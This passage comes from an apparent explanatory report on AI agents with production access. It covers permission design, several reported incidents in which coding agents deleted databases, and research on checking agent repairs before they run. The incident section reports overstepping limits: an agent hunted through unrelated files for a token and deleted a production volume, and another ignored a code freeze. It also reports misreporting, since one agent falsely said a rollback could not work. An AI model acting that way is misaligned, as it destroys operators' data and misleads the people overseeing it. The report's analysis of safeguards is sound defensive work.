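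Companies report the same trend. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) quotes an executive at the security vendor Illumio, who says companies plan to tighten access once they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes." ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* describes a vendor's survey of 800 IT leaders, in which the share of organisations requiring human review of high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to a quarter in six months.

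Sometimes an agent gains access through a deliberate decision rather than authority creep. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, access it would have refused to grant a year earlier. Anthropic made that choice openly, after weighing the possible damage against the benefits and improving its safeguards.

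People can also lose trust in an agent. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. But an agent may go months without using its excess authority, and during that time nobody has a reason to reconsider it.

### How much access goes unused?

The largest measurement of unused permissions covers human workers rather than agents. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) examined 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers and found that 96% went unused over 90 days. An agent that inherits a worker's access also gets the permissions the worker never uses, but the report doesn't measure how much access companies give to agents directly. Oso sells tools for managing agents' permissions, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

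Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, automated jobs much like the shop's pipeline. The study found that 99.8% of them had more permissions than they needed. An agent that can trigger one of these workflows gains some of the workflow's authority, though the workflows themselves aren't AI agents either.

The evidence on agents themselves is weaker and comes mostly from surveys. In 1Password's survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff, agents reached about twice as much data as anyone had approved. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* covers a survey of 202 IT and security leaders commissioned by the vendor Cequence. In that survey, 48.5% were very confident their agents had no excess access, but only 32.7% set agents up with the minimum access they needed.

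These surveys are reasonable evidence that excess access is common, but they don't reliably show how much there is. The vendors behind them sell solutions to the problem, and many respondents can't see what their agents do. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, 84% claimed to see how AI uses their systems and data, but only 49% could audit every action an agent takes.

### Separate identities and expiring credentials

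Giving an agent its own identity lets a team limit the agent's access without limiting an engineer's. It also makes the shop's merge rule enforceable. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The user's credentials stay outside the agent's isolated environment, and the agent gets a single-session token with fewer permissions. Cancelling the token doesn't affect the user's access.

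Giving an agent its own identity doesn't by itself prevent the confused deputy problem. In the hypothetical example, the new employee could see too much because the marketing agent had its own identity. One solution is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person asking have permission for it. This works for a request from an employee, but when an alert triggers the agent, there is no person whose permissions can be checked, so only the agent's own limits apply.

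Another approach is to grant permissions separately for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is practical because agents receive their tasks as text, from which a program can work out the permissions needed. An agent can't misuse a credential it was never given, however capable it is. But a task such as "find out why checkout is slow" doesn't specify whether the repair will need a restart or a database change, so an operations agent would need read access to investigate and then a second grant for the repair.

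Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to make these extra grants temporary. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each loan expires after a set time and uses part of a budget that refills gradually. The agent can see how much of the budget each loan uses and can return access early.

The price rises with the power of the permission. As an example, they give reading a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. It also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, through a multiplier:

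$$s = \frac{1}{1 - \phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the combination that the agent already has. One such combination is reading untrusted text, seeing sensitive data, and being able to change something or send information out. The multiplier is 1.5 if the agent has one of these abilities and 3 if it has two, and the system always refuses to grant the third.

This rule would severely restrict an operations agent. If it reads logs containing visitors' text and customer data, it can't repair the checkout in the same session. The shop would have to keep customer data out of the logs or have a person start a separate session for the repair. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the system, and it's an open question whether an agent would use the prices sensibly.

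Some evidence suggests it helps to show agents how much access each tool has. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models on 544 scenarios. Labelling each tool with its access level and cost reduced unnecessarily powerful choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. In the best result, which combined the labels with an instruction to use the least access, an agent completed 51.1% of scenarios safely, up from 18.8%. Almost half the scenarios were still not completed safely, so labels can't replace limits on the credentials themselves.

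### Removing permissions and reviewing the chain

Expiry dates don't help with permissions that an agent already holds permanently. A team can remove the ones the agent doesn't use, but 90 days without use doesn't prove that a permission is unnecessary. A shop may restore its database from a backup only once every two years, but need the permission urgently when it does. Temporary access suits rare repairs like this better than permanent access or none.

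*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and found that few let users change or cancel permissions they had already granted. Most of the five commercial agents it examined allowed this.

When a team gives an agent a new tool, it should review everything connected to that tool. The team can list each place where the agent can now write, then find every person and program that acts on what appears there. It then does the same for each of those programs until it reaches production or finds no more paths. At the shop, this review would have revealed both the merge rule and the deployment bot in the chat.

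The team also has to repeat the review when it changes another part of the chain. A new licence made Tymshare's compiler dangerous even though the compiler itself had not changed. Similarly, the shop's agent would gain authority if someone raised the limit for automatic merges from ten lines to a hundred.

### When tight access slows a repair

The main argument against narrow access is that it can prolong an outage. An agent that has found the cause but can't apply the fix must wait for someone to wake up, understand the problem and approve more access. The shop may lose orders every minute until then.

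Expiring credentials can also cause outages. A network administrator in 1Password's survey described a major failure caused by an agent using an expired credential. The team took a long time to find the cause because it kept almost no records of what its automated accounts did.

Emergency access that expires automatically is a compromise between permanent write access and read-only access. Suppose the shop's agent can normally only read, but the on-call engineer can give it permission to restart the checkout or roll it back for 30 minutes. The memory leak triggers an alert at 03:07, and the next crash is due at 06:07. Even if the engineer takes 20 minutes to respond, the agent can roll back the checkout before the crash, and its extra access ends before 04:00 without anyone having to remember to revoke it.

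The delay matters more when retries are overloading a service, because orders fail throughout the wait. For such cases, the shop could permanently allow the agent to take one limited action, such as temporarily reducing incoming traffic, and require approval for anything else.

Automatic expiry needs some care to work:

- An alert alone shouldn't unlock the access, because an attacker could trigger one to give the agent more power.
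- The agent shouldn't be able to create credentials or change permissions during the emergency. Otherwise it could leave behind access that outlasts the 30 minutes.
- A long repair needs a warning before the access expires, so that an engineer can extend it. Losing access halfway through a database change could be worse than not starting.
- Engineers need another way in if the system that issues the credentials is itself down.

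Expiry also has to stop work in progress. According to Delinea's survey, some organisations can cancel a credential immediately but take longer to end the agent's session, which may keep running in the meantime.

The temporary access could turn back into permanent access if engineers renew it every night. Parkinson and colleagues would make repeated requests harder and, if the need persisted, ask the owner whether to change the agent's normal permissions. The agent might still end up with more access, but someone would have decided to grant it.

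## What happened when agents with production access caused damage?

In four cases between July 2025 and July 2026, an agent with access to production reportedly deleted a database or an entire environment. None involved an attacker. The evidence varies in quality. Two companies confirmed what their platforms allowed, Amazon disputes what its employees told a newspaper, and the only source for the most recent case is one Reddit post.

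### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

Replit is a platform where people build and run software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. After nine days of working with the agent, he told it to freeze the code, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a university blog.

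During the freeze, the agent ran database queries that returned nothing. It then ran destructive commands on the live database and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. An empty result can mean that data is missing or that the query is wrong, and none of the accounts explains why these queries came back empty.

Replit had given the agent direct access to the production database, so it didn't have to find a credential. SaaStr admits in its own account that it never imagined the preview, development and live versions of the app would share a database. By SaaStr's count, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters and kept changing code. The freeze was also only an instruction, and a read-only credential would have protected the data better than the warnings did.

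The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that he tried it anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from production ones. In its current documentation, Replit says its agent reads production data through a read-only copy, which protects the data much better than another warning to the agent would.

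### Kiro: what Amazon disputes

The team behind AWS's coding assistant Kiro keeps its incident agent read-only by default. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers elsewhere in AWS let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December 2025, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the Financial Times story appeared.

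| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment | A misconfigured role, which Amazon calls user error |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | A system that customers use | AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
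| Other incidents | A second outage, involving Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

Cost Explorer shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon says the outage affected only one of its two regions in mainland China and that no customer contacted it about the problem. The outage was small by that account, but this doesn't contradict what the sources said about how it began. One of those sources, a senior AWS employee, also called the outages small "but entirely foreseeable".

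The two sides agree on much of what happened. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters, and Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Kiro inherited those permissions, and The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro's changes normally need sign-off from two people. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the central claim that Kiro had deleted an environment.

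The disagreement about a second incident may partly be about wording. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the Amazon Q incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its later statement that no second event affected AWS could be true if the incident happened in another part of Amazon, or on an internal system that Amazon doesn't count as AWS.

Neither side has explained what problem Kiro was trying to solve or what it read before it acted. Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff.

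### Would a person with the same access have done it?

If Kiro's inherited credential allowed it to delete an environment, the engineer could have deleted it by hand, so Amazon is right that narrower access would have prevented the outage. But broad access explains only why the deletion was possible. Amazon's claim that "the same issue could occur" with manual action doesn't address whether an engineer would have chosen to delete a live system.

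The Verge's reporter guesses that an engineer would scrap and rebuild something only in dire circumstances, which seems right if the engineer knows the system is live. But engineers delete and recreate test environments all the time, and one who mistook production for a test copy might have done the same. It is unknown whether Kiro made that mistake.

By default, Kiro asks before it acts, so either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had configured Kiro not to ask. "User error" is a fair description if an engineer read the request and approved it. If Kiro ran without asking, the engineer's error was to trust it, and the choice to delete was still Kiro's. The senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro didn't ask. Amazon hasn't said whether anyone approved the deletion.

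There are also reasons for caution about both accounts. The Financial Times's sources are unnamed, so outsiders can't tell how close they were to the event. Amazon has an interest in defending Kiro because it sells the tool, and its leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use among employees, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. User error and AI error could both have contributed, since the role had overly broad permissions, no second person had to check the change, and the agent reportedly chose a drastic fix.

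Skipping review is common outside Amazon too. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. 96% said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing.

### Amazon's shopping site in March 2026

Three weeks after the Kiro story, Amazon and the Financial Times were arguing about outages again. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week. The worst, on 5 March, kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained to an outage tracker and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

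The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting about the outages. Only the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Some headlines made much stronger claims, such as *Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* (Harvey, 2026).

Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the incidents. It says that in one of them, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let the engineer's error spread further than they should have. But by its own description, the tool's bad advice was one of the causes, and weak safeguards made the damage worse.

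The only detailed figures come from NDTV, which cites internal documents that Business Insider obtained. It reports that a disruption on 2 March led to 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that the AI assistant Q was one of the triggers. An outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders. It followed a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process, and NDTV doesn't mention an AI tool being involved. If these figures are right, the incident with a known AI link was by far the smaller of the two, and the headlines about AI-written code were linked to the wrong outage.

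Amazon also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV describes a 90-day programme in which two people must review every change to about 335 critical systems. The denial and NDTV's account can both be true if the programme applies whether or not AI was used. But the Financial Times reported a plan for senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues, and Amazon says no such requirement exists.

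According to Amazon, the agent had only given advice, so restricting its permissions wouldn't have helped. The Kiro team had the same problem on a smaller scale when one outdated line in a reference document misled its agent on several tickets.

### PocketOS: a token for domain names

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. It hosted its database with the cloud provider Railway. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database while working on a routine task in staging. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

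The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It had no credential for this, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deleting production volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request naming the volume by its ID, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

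Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token to certain operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment. He concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token for the whole account.

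Abdelwahab seems to be right that project tokens can be limited to an environment, but Crane's complaint about operations is still valid. Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for OAuth, a separate method meant for outside apps. A staging token would have prevented the deletion, but managing the live site's domains required a production token, which might still have been able to delete the database.

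Railway also had a safeguard that the agent's request bypassed. When someone deleted a volume through the website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, but a request to the API erased it immediately. Railway had documented this, and another customer had discovered the difference on 13 April. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told that customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

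The remaining protections were Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules, which warned the agent against destructive actions. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". A careless employee could have done just as much damage with the token, though an employee would have been less likely to search unrelated files for it.

### What PocketOS recovered

Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself. They help if someone damages the data, but deleting the volume deletes them too. Crane restored his newest usable backup, which was three months old, and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving to collect their cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

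Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The API request had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway restored the database and says the customer has "all their data" back. Railway has an interest in saying so, but Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that Crane also posted that the data had been recovered, and Tom's Hardware reports the recovery too. PocketOS and its customers lost days of work, but apparently no data permanently.

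Railway now delays API deletions for 48 hours as well, and delays deleting the backups. The fix may be incomplete. In the forum thread *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, Subham, a user who had deleted a whole project from the command line, was told that command-line and API deletions are immediate and permanent. The reply is undated, so it may describe the old behaviour.

The disaster backups also don't cover every kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told this was a very different scenario, because PocketOS had lost a volume, which Railway itself manages.

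### Claude Opus 5: the live database as scratch space

The July 2026 case was a deletion inside a database. A developer had asked Claude Opus 5 to help rework the comparison pages of a personal website. He connected it directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes what happened next, based on the developer's Reddit post.

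The site used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through migrations, files that each record one change. To work out the structure the migrations produce, Prisma can replay them in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables. It then began to rebuild them from outdated migrations that didn't include the tables for blog posts and API keys, which left the database without those two tables.

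The command sounds harmless because a "diff" is a comparison. An engineer who approved commands by name might well have allowed it, and so might a filter that looks for words such as "delete". The command was dangerous because of the address it was given. A separate test database or a credential that couldn't remove tables would have prevented the loss.

Within minutes, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer it had destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July and records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The technical account is plausible because Prisma is supposed to empty a shadow database, but the rest depends on one person's description of a hobby project.

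### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After the agent's deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked it why. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record", and Live Science used the line as a headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by continuing the text in its context. When the user asked why the deletion had happened, that text already included the safety rules and the deletion, so an apology listing the broken rules was likely whatever had caused the deletion. The apology doesn't record how the model chose the command. Any plans the model wrote down before it acted would be better evidence.

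The details of the PocketOS confession support this. One of the rules the agent said it had broken prohibits destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, but the agent hadn't used git. It stretched the rule to cover a request to Railway, which looks more like finding reasons to blame itself than remembering why it acted.

Parts of a confession are still useful because an engineer can check them. The agent said it hadn't read Railway's documentation, and a record of the session would confirm or refute that, but it couldn't confirm that the agent "guessed" in the sense a person would mean.

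Replit's agent also said that it had panicked, and it wrongly told Lemkin that the rollback wouldn't work, which he could test. He told Fortune that he should have challenged what it told him. If he had believed it, he could have lost data that he was able to recover. The Opus 5 agent's message was more useful because it came early and reported damage that the developer could see for himself. The message doesn't explain why the agent supplied the wrong address.

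### Feedback loops and single mistakes

In the PocketOS incident, the agent read one error and made one disastrous request. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the result led it to do further damage, so this wasn't a feedback loop. The agent in the Opus 5 case also ran a single wrong command, but the feedback it read afterwards made it stop, which limited the harm.

The Replit incident comes closest to a harmful feedback loop. The agent had been changing an app connected to the live database, and when the database returned empty results, it reacted by running more commands. If its earlier changes had caused the empty results, this would be a complete feedback loop. But the cause is unknown, so the evidence supports only the conclusion that the agent misread the results and responded destructively.

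Kiro could have been in a feedback loop if it was repairing a fault it had helped create, but that isn't in the published accounts. In the retail incident, any loop ran through the engineer who followed the tool's advice, and there is no sign that the tool received information about the effects and gave further advice.

None of these cases resembles the AWS outage of October 2025, in which automated systems kept reacting to the effects of their own actions for hours. Abdelwahab claims that an agent that makes a mistake "tends to keep going" and may make things worse, but he gives no data, and the Opus 5 agent did the opposite. Agents did cause harm through repeated changes in the benchmarks, but the best-known production incidents mostly involved single actions.

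### What a count of incidents can't show

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI agents. Even if every case is accurate, 188 isn't a rate, because the number of cases in a collection depends on three things:

$$C = N \times p \times r$$

Here $N$ is the number of times people ran agents, $p$ is the chance that a run causes damage, and $r$ is the chance that the damage becomes public and enters the collection. If the collection includes every harmful run, 188 cases in a million runs means that about one run in 5,300 causes damage, and 188 in a billion means one in 5.3 million. If it includes only one harmful run in a hundred, both rates are a hundred times higher.

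For the same reason, a rising count doesn't show that agents are becoming more dangerous. If companies run agents twice as often and nothing else changes, the number of cases doubles. A rising count also doesn't show that agents are worse than engineers. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but others can't judge that unless it publishes the number of changes and failures with and without those tools.

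Collections of these incidents also leave out cases that were never made public, such as when a company restores a backup and tells no one. Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses to large audiences, and the Kiro outage became public because employees talked to a newspaper.

Incident collections can also misreport outcomes. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), whose summary is AI-generated, refers to permanent data loss, although the rollback worked. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records significant data loss, although Railway recovered the database. Adding up losses from these entries would overstate the total.

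Several reports of one incident don't make it better established. The AI Incident Database lists three for the Opus 5 case: the original Reddit post and two later write-ups. One write-up changes the date to early August, so someone matching reports by date could count the incident twice. Other details also change in the retelling. Business Today reports that the PocketOS agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources", but that detail doesn't appear in Crane's account.

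A useful estimate of $p$ also requires records of many runs that caused no damage. If a team has $n$ similar, independent runs and none causes damage, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below $3/n$. If an agent made 250 changes a month, matching the pace of the Kiro team's investigations, a month without damage would let its team rule out only rates above 1.2%. To show that fewer than one run in 10,000 causes damage, the team would need 30,000 runs without damage, which would take ten years at the same pace. Teams could get there sooner by pooling their records, but only if their agents had similar access and did similar work.

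## How can an agent's changes be limited before they take effect?

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do, but an agent that repairs systems still needs some power to change them. A team can therefore also check each change before it takes effect.

Most checks are much better at stopping a wrong value than at stopping the wrong remedy. Suppose that at 03:10 the shop's agent proposes raising the checkout's memory limit from 512 to 1,024 MiB. This edit is harmless, but it won't stop the leak. If the agent set the limit to 100 MiB by mistake, the checkout wouldn't have enough memory to start.

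### Separate roles for reading and writing

An agent doesn't need to change anything while it is still looking for the cause of a problem. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four agents. The Probe runs read-only commands, and the Compressor summarises the results. The Observer plans the investigation from those summaries and never interacts with the system directly. Only the Executor can make changes, using commands on an approved list, and it can have the Probe check the system again before acting.

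This stops a command like the Prisma "diff" from changing something during an investigation. But the Executor carries out the Observer's instructions, so if the Observer wrongly concludes that the checkout needs more memory, the Executor will raise the limit.

Yang and colleagues tested AOI on 86 AIOpsLab tasks, which use faults injected into three demonstration applications. With the small open model Qwen3-14B, AOI solved 66.3% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9% for Stratus on the same model. But a team handling a live incident can't choose the best of five attempts, and the average attempt solved 38.6% of the tasks. On the 13 repair tasks, the average was 23.1%.

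The researchers credit much of the gain to separating reading from writing, but they didn't test the separation on its own, and AOI also handles memory and summaries differently from Stratus. They didn't count harmful changes either, so the result is weak evidence about safety.

### A fixed list of actions

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system in which the model chooses a target and one of five actions but can't write commands. The actions are restarting a service, draining it (no longer sending it new work), shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting the rate of requests, and restoring an earlier configuration.

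None of these actions raises a memory limit. The shop could add one that sets the checkout's limit anywhere between 512 and 2,048 MiB. A program would then refuse 100 MiB and accept 1,024 MiB. The range includes only limits the checkout can run with, but a limit within it might still not fix the checkout.

Fixed code can also make the edit instead of the model. In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026), the model specifies a setting and its new value, and the code changes only that setting in the configuration file. This guarantees that nothing else in the file changes, but the model still chooses the value.

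A list of permitted actions should also limit their total effect. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates an attack that splits a payment into small pieces, each too small to need approval. The attack always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one.

### A rehearsal in a copy of the system

GuardedAct next tries each proposed action in a simplified copy of the system. Small stand-ins for the services replay the last five minutes of telemetry, and the simulator follows the action's effects for 60 simulated seconds. This takes about eight seconds of real time.

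A copy that ran the real checkout would expose the 100 MiB mistake immediately, because the checkout wouldn't start. Stand-ins that replay telemetry might miss it, since they don't run the checkout's code. Neither kind of copy would expose the leak within a minute, because the leak adds less than 2 MiB in that time.

*Diviner* (2026) lists other things that replaying past incidents can't reproduce, including changes in permissions, throttling, and the timing of several systems acting at once. The AWS outage of October 2025 depended on that kind of timing, so a replay would probably have missed it. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) similarly notes that tests of repair scripts written by language models have shown that the scripts work as scripts, but not that they are safe in production.

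### Scoring the blast radius

GuardedAct uses the rehearsal to estimate the blast radius of an action $a$:

$$B(a) = \sum_{s} w(s)\,p(s \mid a)$$

The sum covers every service $s$ within three dependency steps of the target. The weight $w(s)$ is the service's request rate, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the share of simulated time in which the service is degraded. A service counts as degraded when its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate is up by more than five percentage points.

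A second score combines the blast radius with how easily the team could reverse the action:

$$RC(a) = 1 - \frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,\bigl(1 - r(a)\bigr)$$

Here $B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for this incident, and $r(a)$ is a fixed reversibility score for each type of action. Restoring a configuration scores 0.90 and a restart scores 0.10. GuardedAct runs an action automatically if $RC$ is at least 0.6, and otherwise refers it to a person.

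This formula has two weaknesses. Restoring a configuration can never score below 0.90, so it always runs automatically, even if the rehearsal shows every service failing. An action's score also depends on what else the model proposes. A restart scores 0.10 and needs approval if it is the most disruptive proposal, but it scores 0.70 and runs automatically if the model also proposes something three times as disruptive. A fixed maximum for $B(a)$ would solve both problems.

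Cai and colleagues injected five faults into one demonstration social network and ran each 100 times. "Services harmed" is the share of previously unaffected services that were degraded after the repair.

| Method | Recovered | Services harmed | Rollbacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs its own repair | 64.0% | 25.6% | 55% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Model with the five actions only | 78.0% | 14.2% | 70% |
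| Full GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% |

More than half of the reduction in harm came from the list of actions, which is also the simplest part to build. Full GuardedAct passed 35% of actions to a person, yet its average recovery time was only 61 seconds, so the test can't have included a realistic wait for an engineer to respond.

Cai and colleagues also assumed in their test that GuardedAct received a good diagnosis. They acknowledge that an action aimed at the wrong service can still run if it looks safe in the rehearsal.

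### When is it worth acting?

An action can have a small blast radius and still do more harm than good on average. For example, if a fix has an 80% chance of shortening an outage by 30 minutes and a 20% chance of lengthening it by 240 minutes, it lengthens the outage by 24 minutes on average.

$$\text{expected gain} = 0.8 \times 30 = 24 \qquad \text{expected loss} = 0.2 \times 240 = 48$$

The agent should not act, because it would lose 24 minutes on average. If a rollback reduced the time lost on a wrong fix to 40 minutes, the expected loss would be 8 minutes, and the agent should act.

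The agent would need to be right more than 89% of the time without the rollback, but only 57% with it. Even if the rollback failed one time in ten, as in GuardedAct's test, the expected loss would be 12 minutes. If five minutes of further checks raised the chance of a correct fix to 95%, acting would gain 11.5 minutes on average, even without the rollback.

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, treat this choice as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of decisions with a limit on some cost. It consists of

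$$\langle S, A, P, r, c, \gamma \rangle, \qquad A = A_{\text{exec}} \cup \{\text{escalate},\ \text{wait},\ \text{no-op}\}$$

- $S$ is the set of states. Each includes the diagnosis, its confidence, the telemetry and how busy the on-call engineers are.
- $A$ is the set of choices. The agent can carry out a repair from $A_{\text{exec}}$, escalate to a person, wait for more evidence, or deliberately do nothing (no-op).
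- $P$ gives the probability of each next state after a choice.
- $r$ is the reward. It is 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for a partial repair or an escalation, and $-\kappa$ for a repair that fails or makes things worse, where $\kappa$ is a positive number.
- $c$ is the cost. It is 1 for a repair that fails or makes things worse, and 0 otherwise.
- $\gamma$ is a discount that gives later results less weight.

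The agent needs a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

The team sets a budget $\varepsilon$ for wrong repairs. A useless restart uses as much of this budget as a deleted database, so the system also checks every repair against separate limits on blast radius, irreversibility and uncertainty.

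In one test, a network fault hit a payment service. The runbook would have restarted the service, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The restart exceeded the limit on irreversibility, so the system moved connections away from the service instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

Dai and colleagues tested the system on Train Ticket, a demonstration application with 41 services, using 11 kinds of injected fault. It learned from the logs of a simulated operator that made a quarter of its choices at random. The system's rate of wrong repairs was 11.2%, compared with 18.3% for a fixed runbook.

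That is an improvement but still over the 10% budget. With a 5% budget, the rate was 7.8%. Lowering the budget therefore lowers the rate, but the budget is not the hard limit the formula suggests.

The system also resolved slightly more incidents than the runbook (78.6% compared with 76.1%), but its figure includes incidents that people resolved. It escalated 36.5% of its decisions, while the runbook escalated none. The comparison is fairer when each method is adjusted to escalate about 34% of decisions. The system then made wrong repairs 11.4% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the best alternative.

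The system escalates less when the on-call engineers are busy. This protects their attention, but they are often busy because of a large incident, when a wrong repair could do the most damage.

### A certificate for each change

A change that was safe when someone approved it may no longer be safe a few minutes later. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, He and Yu (2026) address this with a signed certificate for each change. The agent has no production credentials and can only submit proposals.

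1. A program turns the proposal into a contract that states the target, the exact change, the conditions it requires and how to reverse it.
2. The program attaches a digital fingerprint of the evidence, such as the memory charts and the alert.
3. It scores the possible consequences and assigns one of six levels. At the lowest level, the agent may only read. Restarting a service that stores no data needs only an automatic rule check, while changing a firewall also needs a person's signature. Agents may never delete audit logs.
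4. If the proposal passes, the system issues a certificate that covers only this contract and soon expires.
5. A separate program, the broker, holds the production credentials. Just before acting, it checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the system still matches the evidence.

If an engineer rolled back the checkout service at 03:12, the broker could refuse an agent's request at 03:13 to raise the memory limit, because the agent's evidence would be from before the rollback.

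The certificate shows what evidence supported a change, but not that the evidence was true. Text that an attacker planted in a log would also get a valid fingerprint, so this method still needs a defence like AIOpsShield to clean the telemetry first.

He and Yu submitted 500 proposals five times each. The system admitted unsafe changes at a rate of 0.4% and needed 68.2% fewer human approvals than a queue in which people review everything. But the test ran on one workstation with simulated targets. The paper also doesn't report how many of the proposals were unsafe, so the 0.4% is hard to interpret.

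### What does a reviewer need to see?

A person asked to approve an agent's action often sees only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

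In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much improving approval prompts helps. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's actions in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
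|---|---|---|---|
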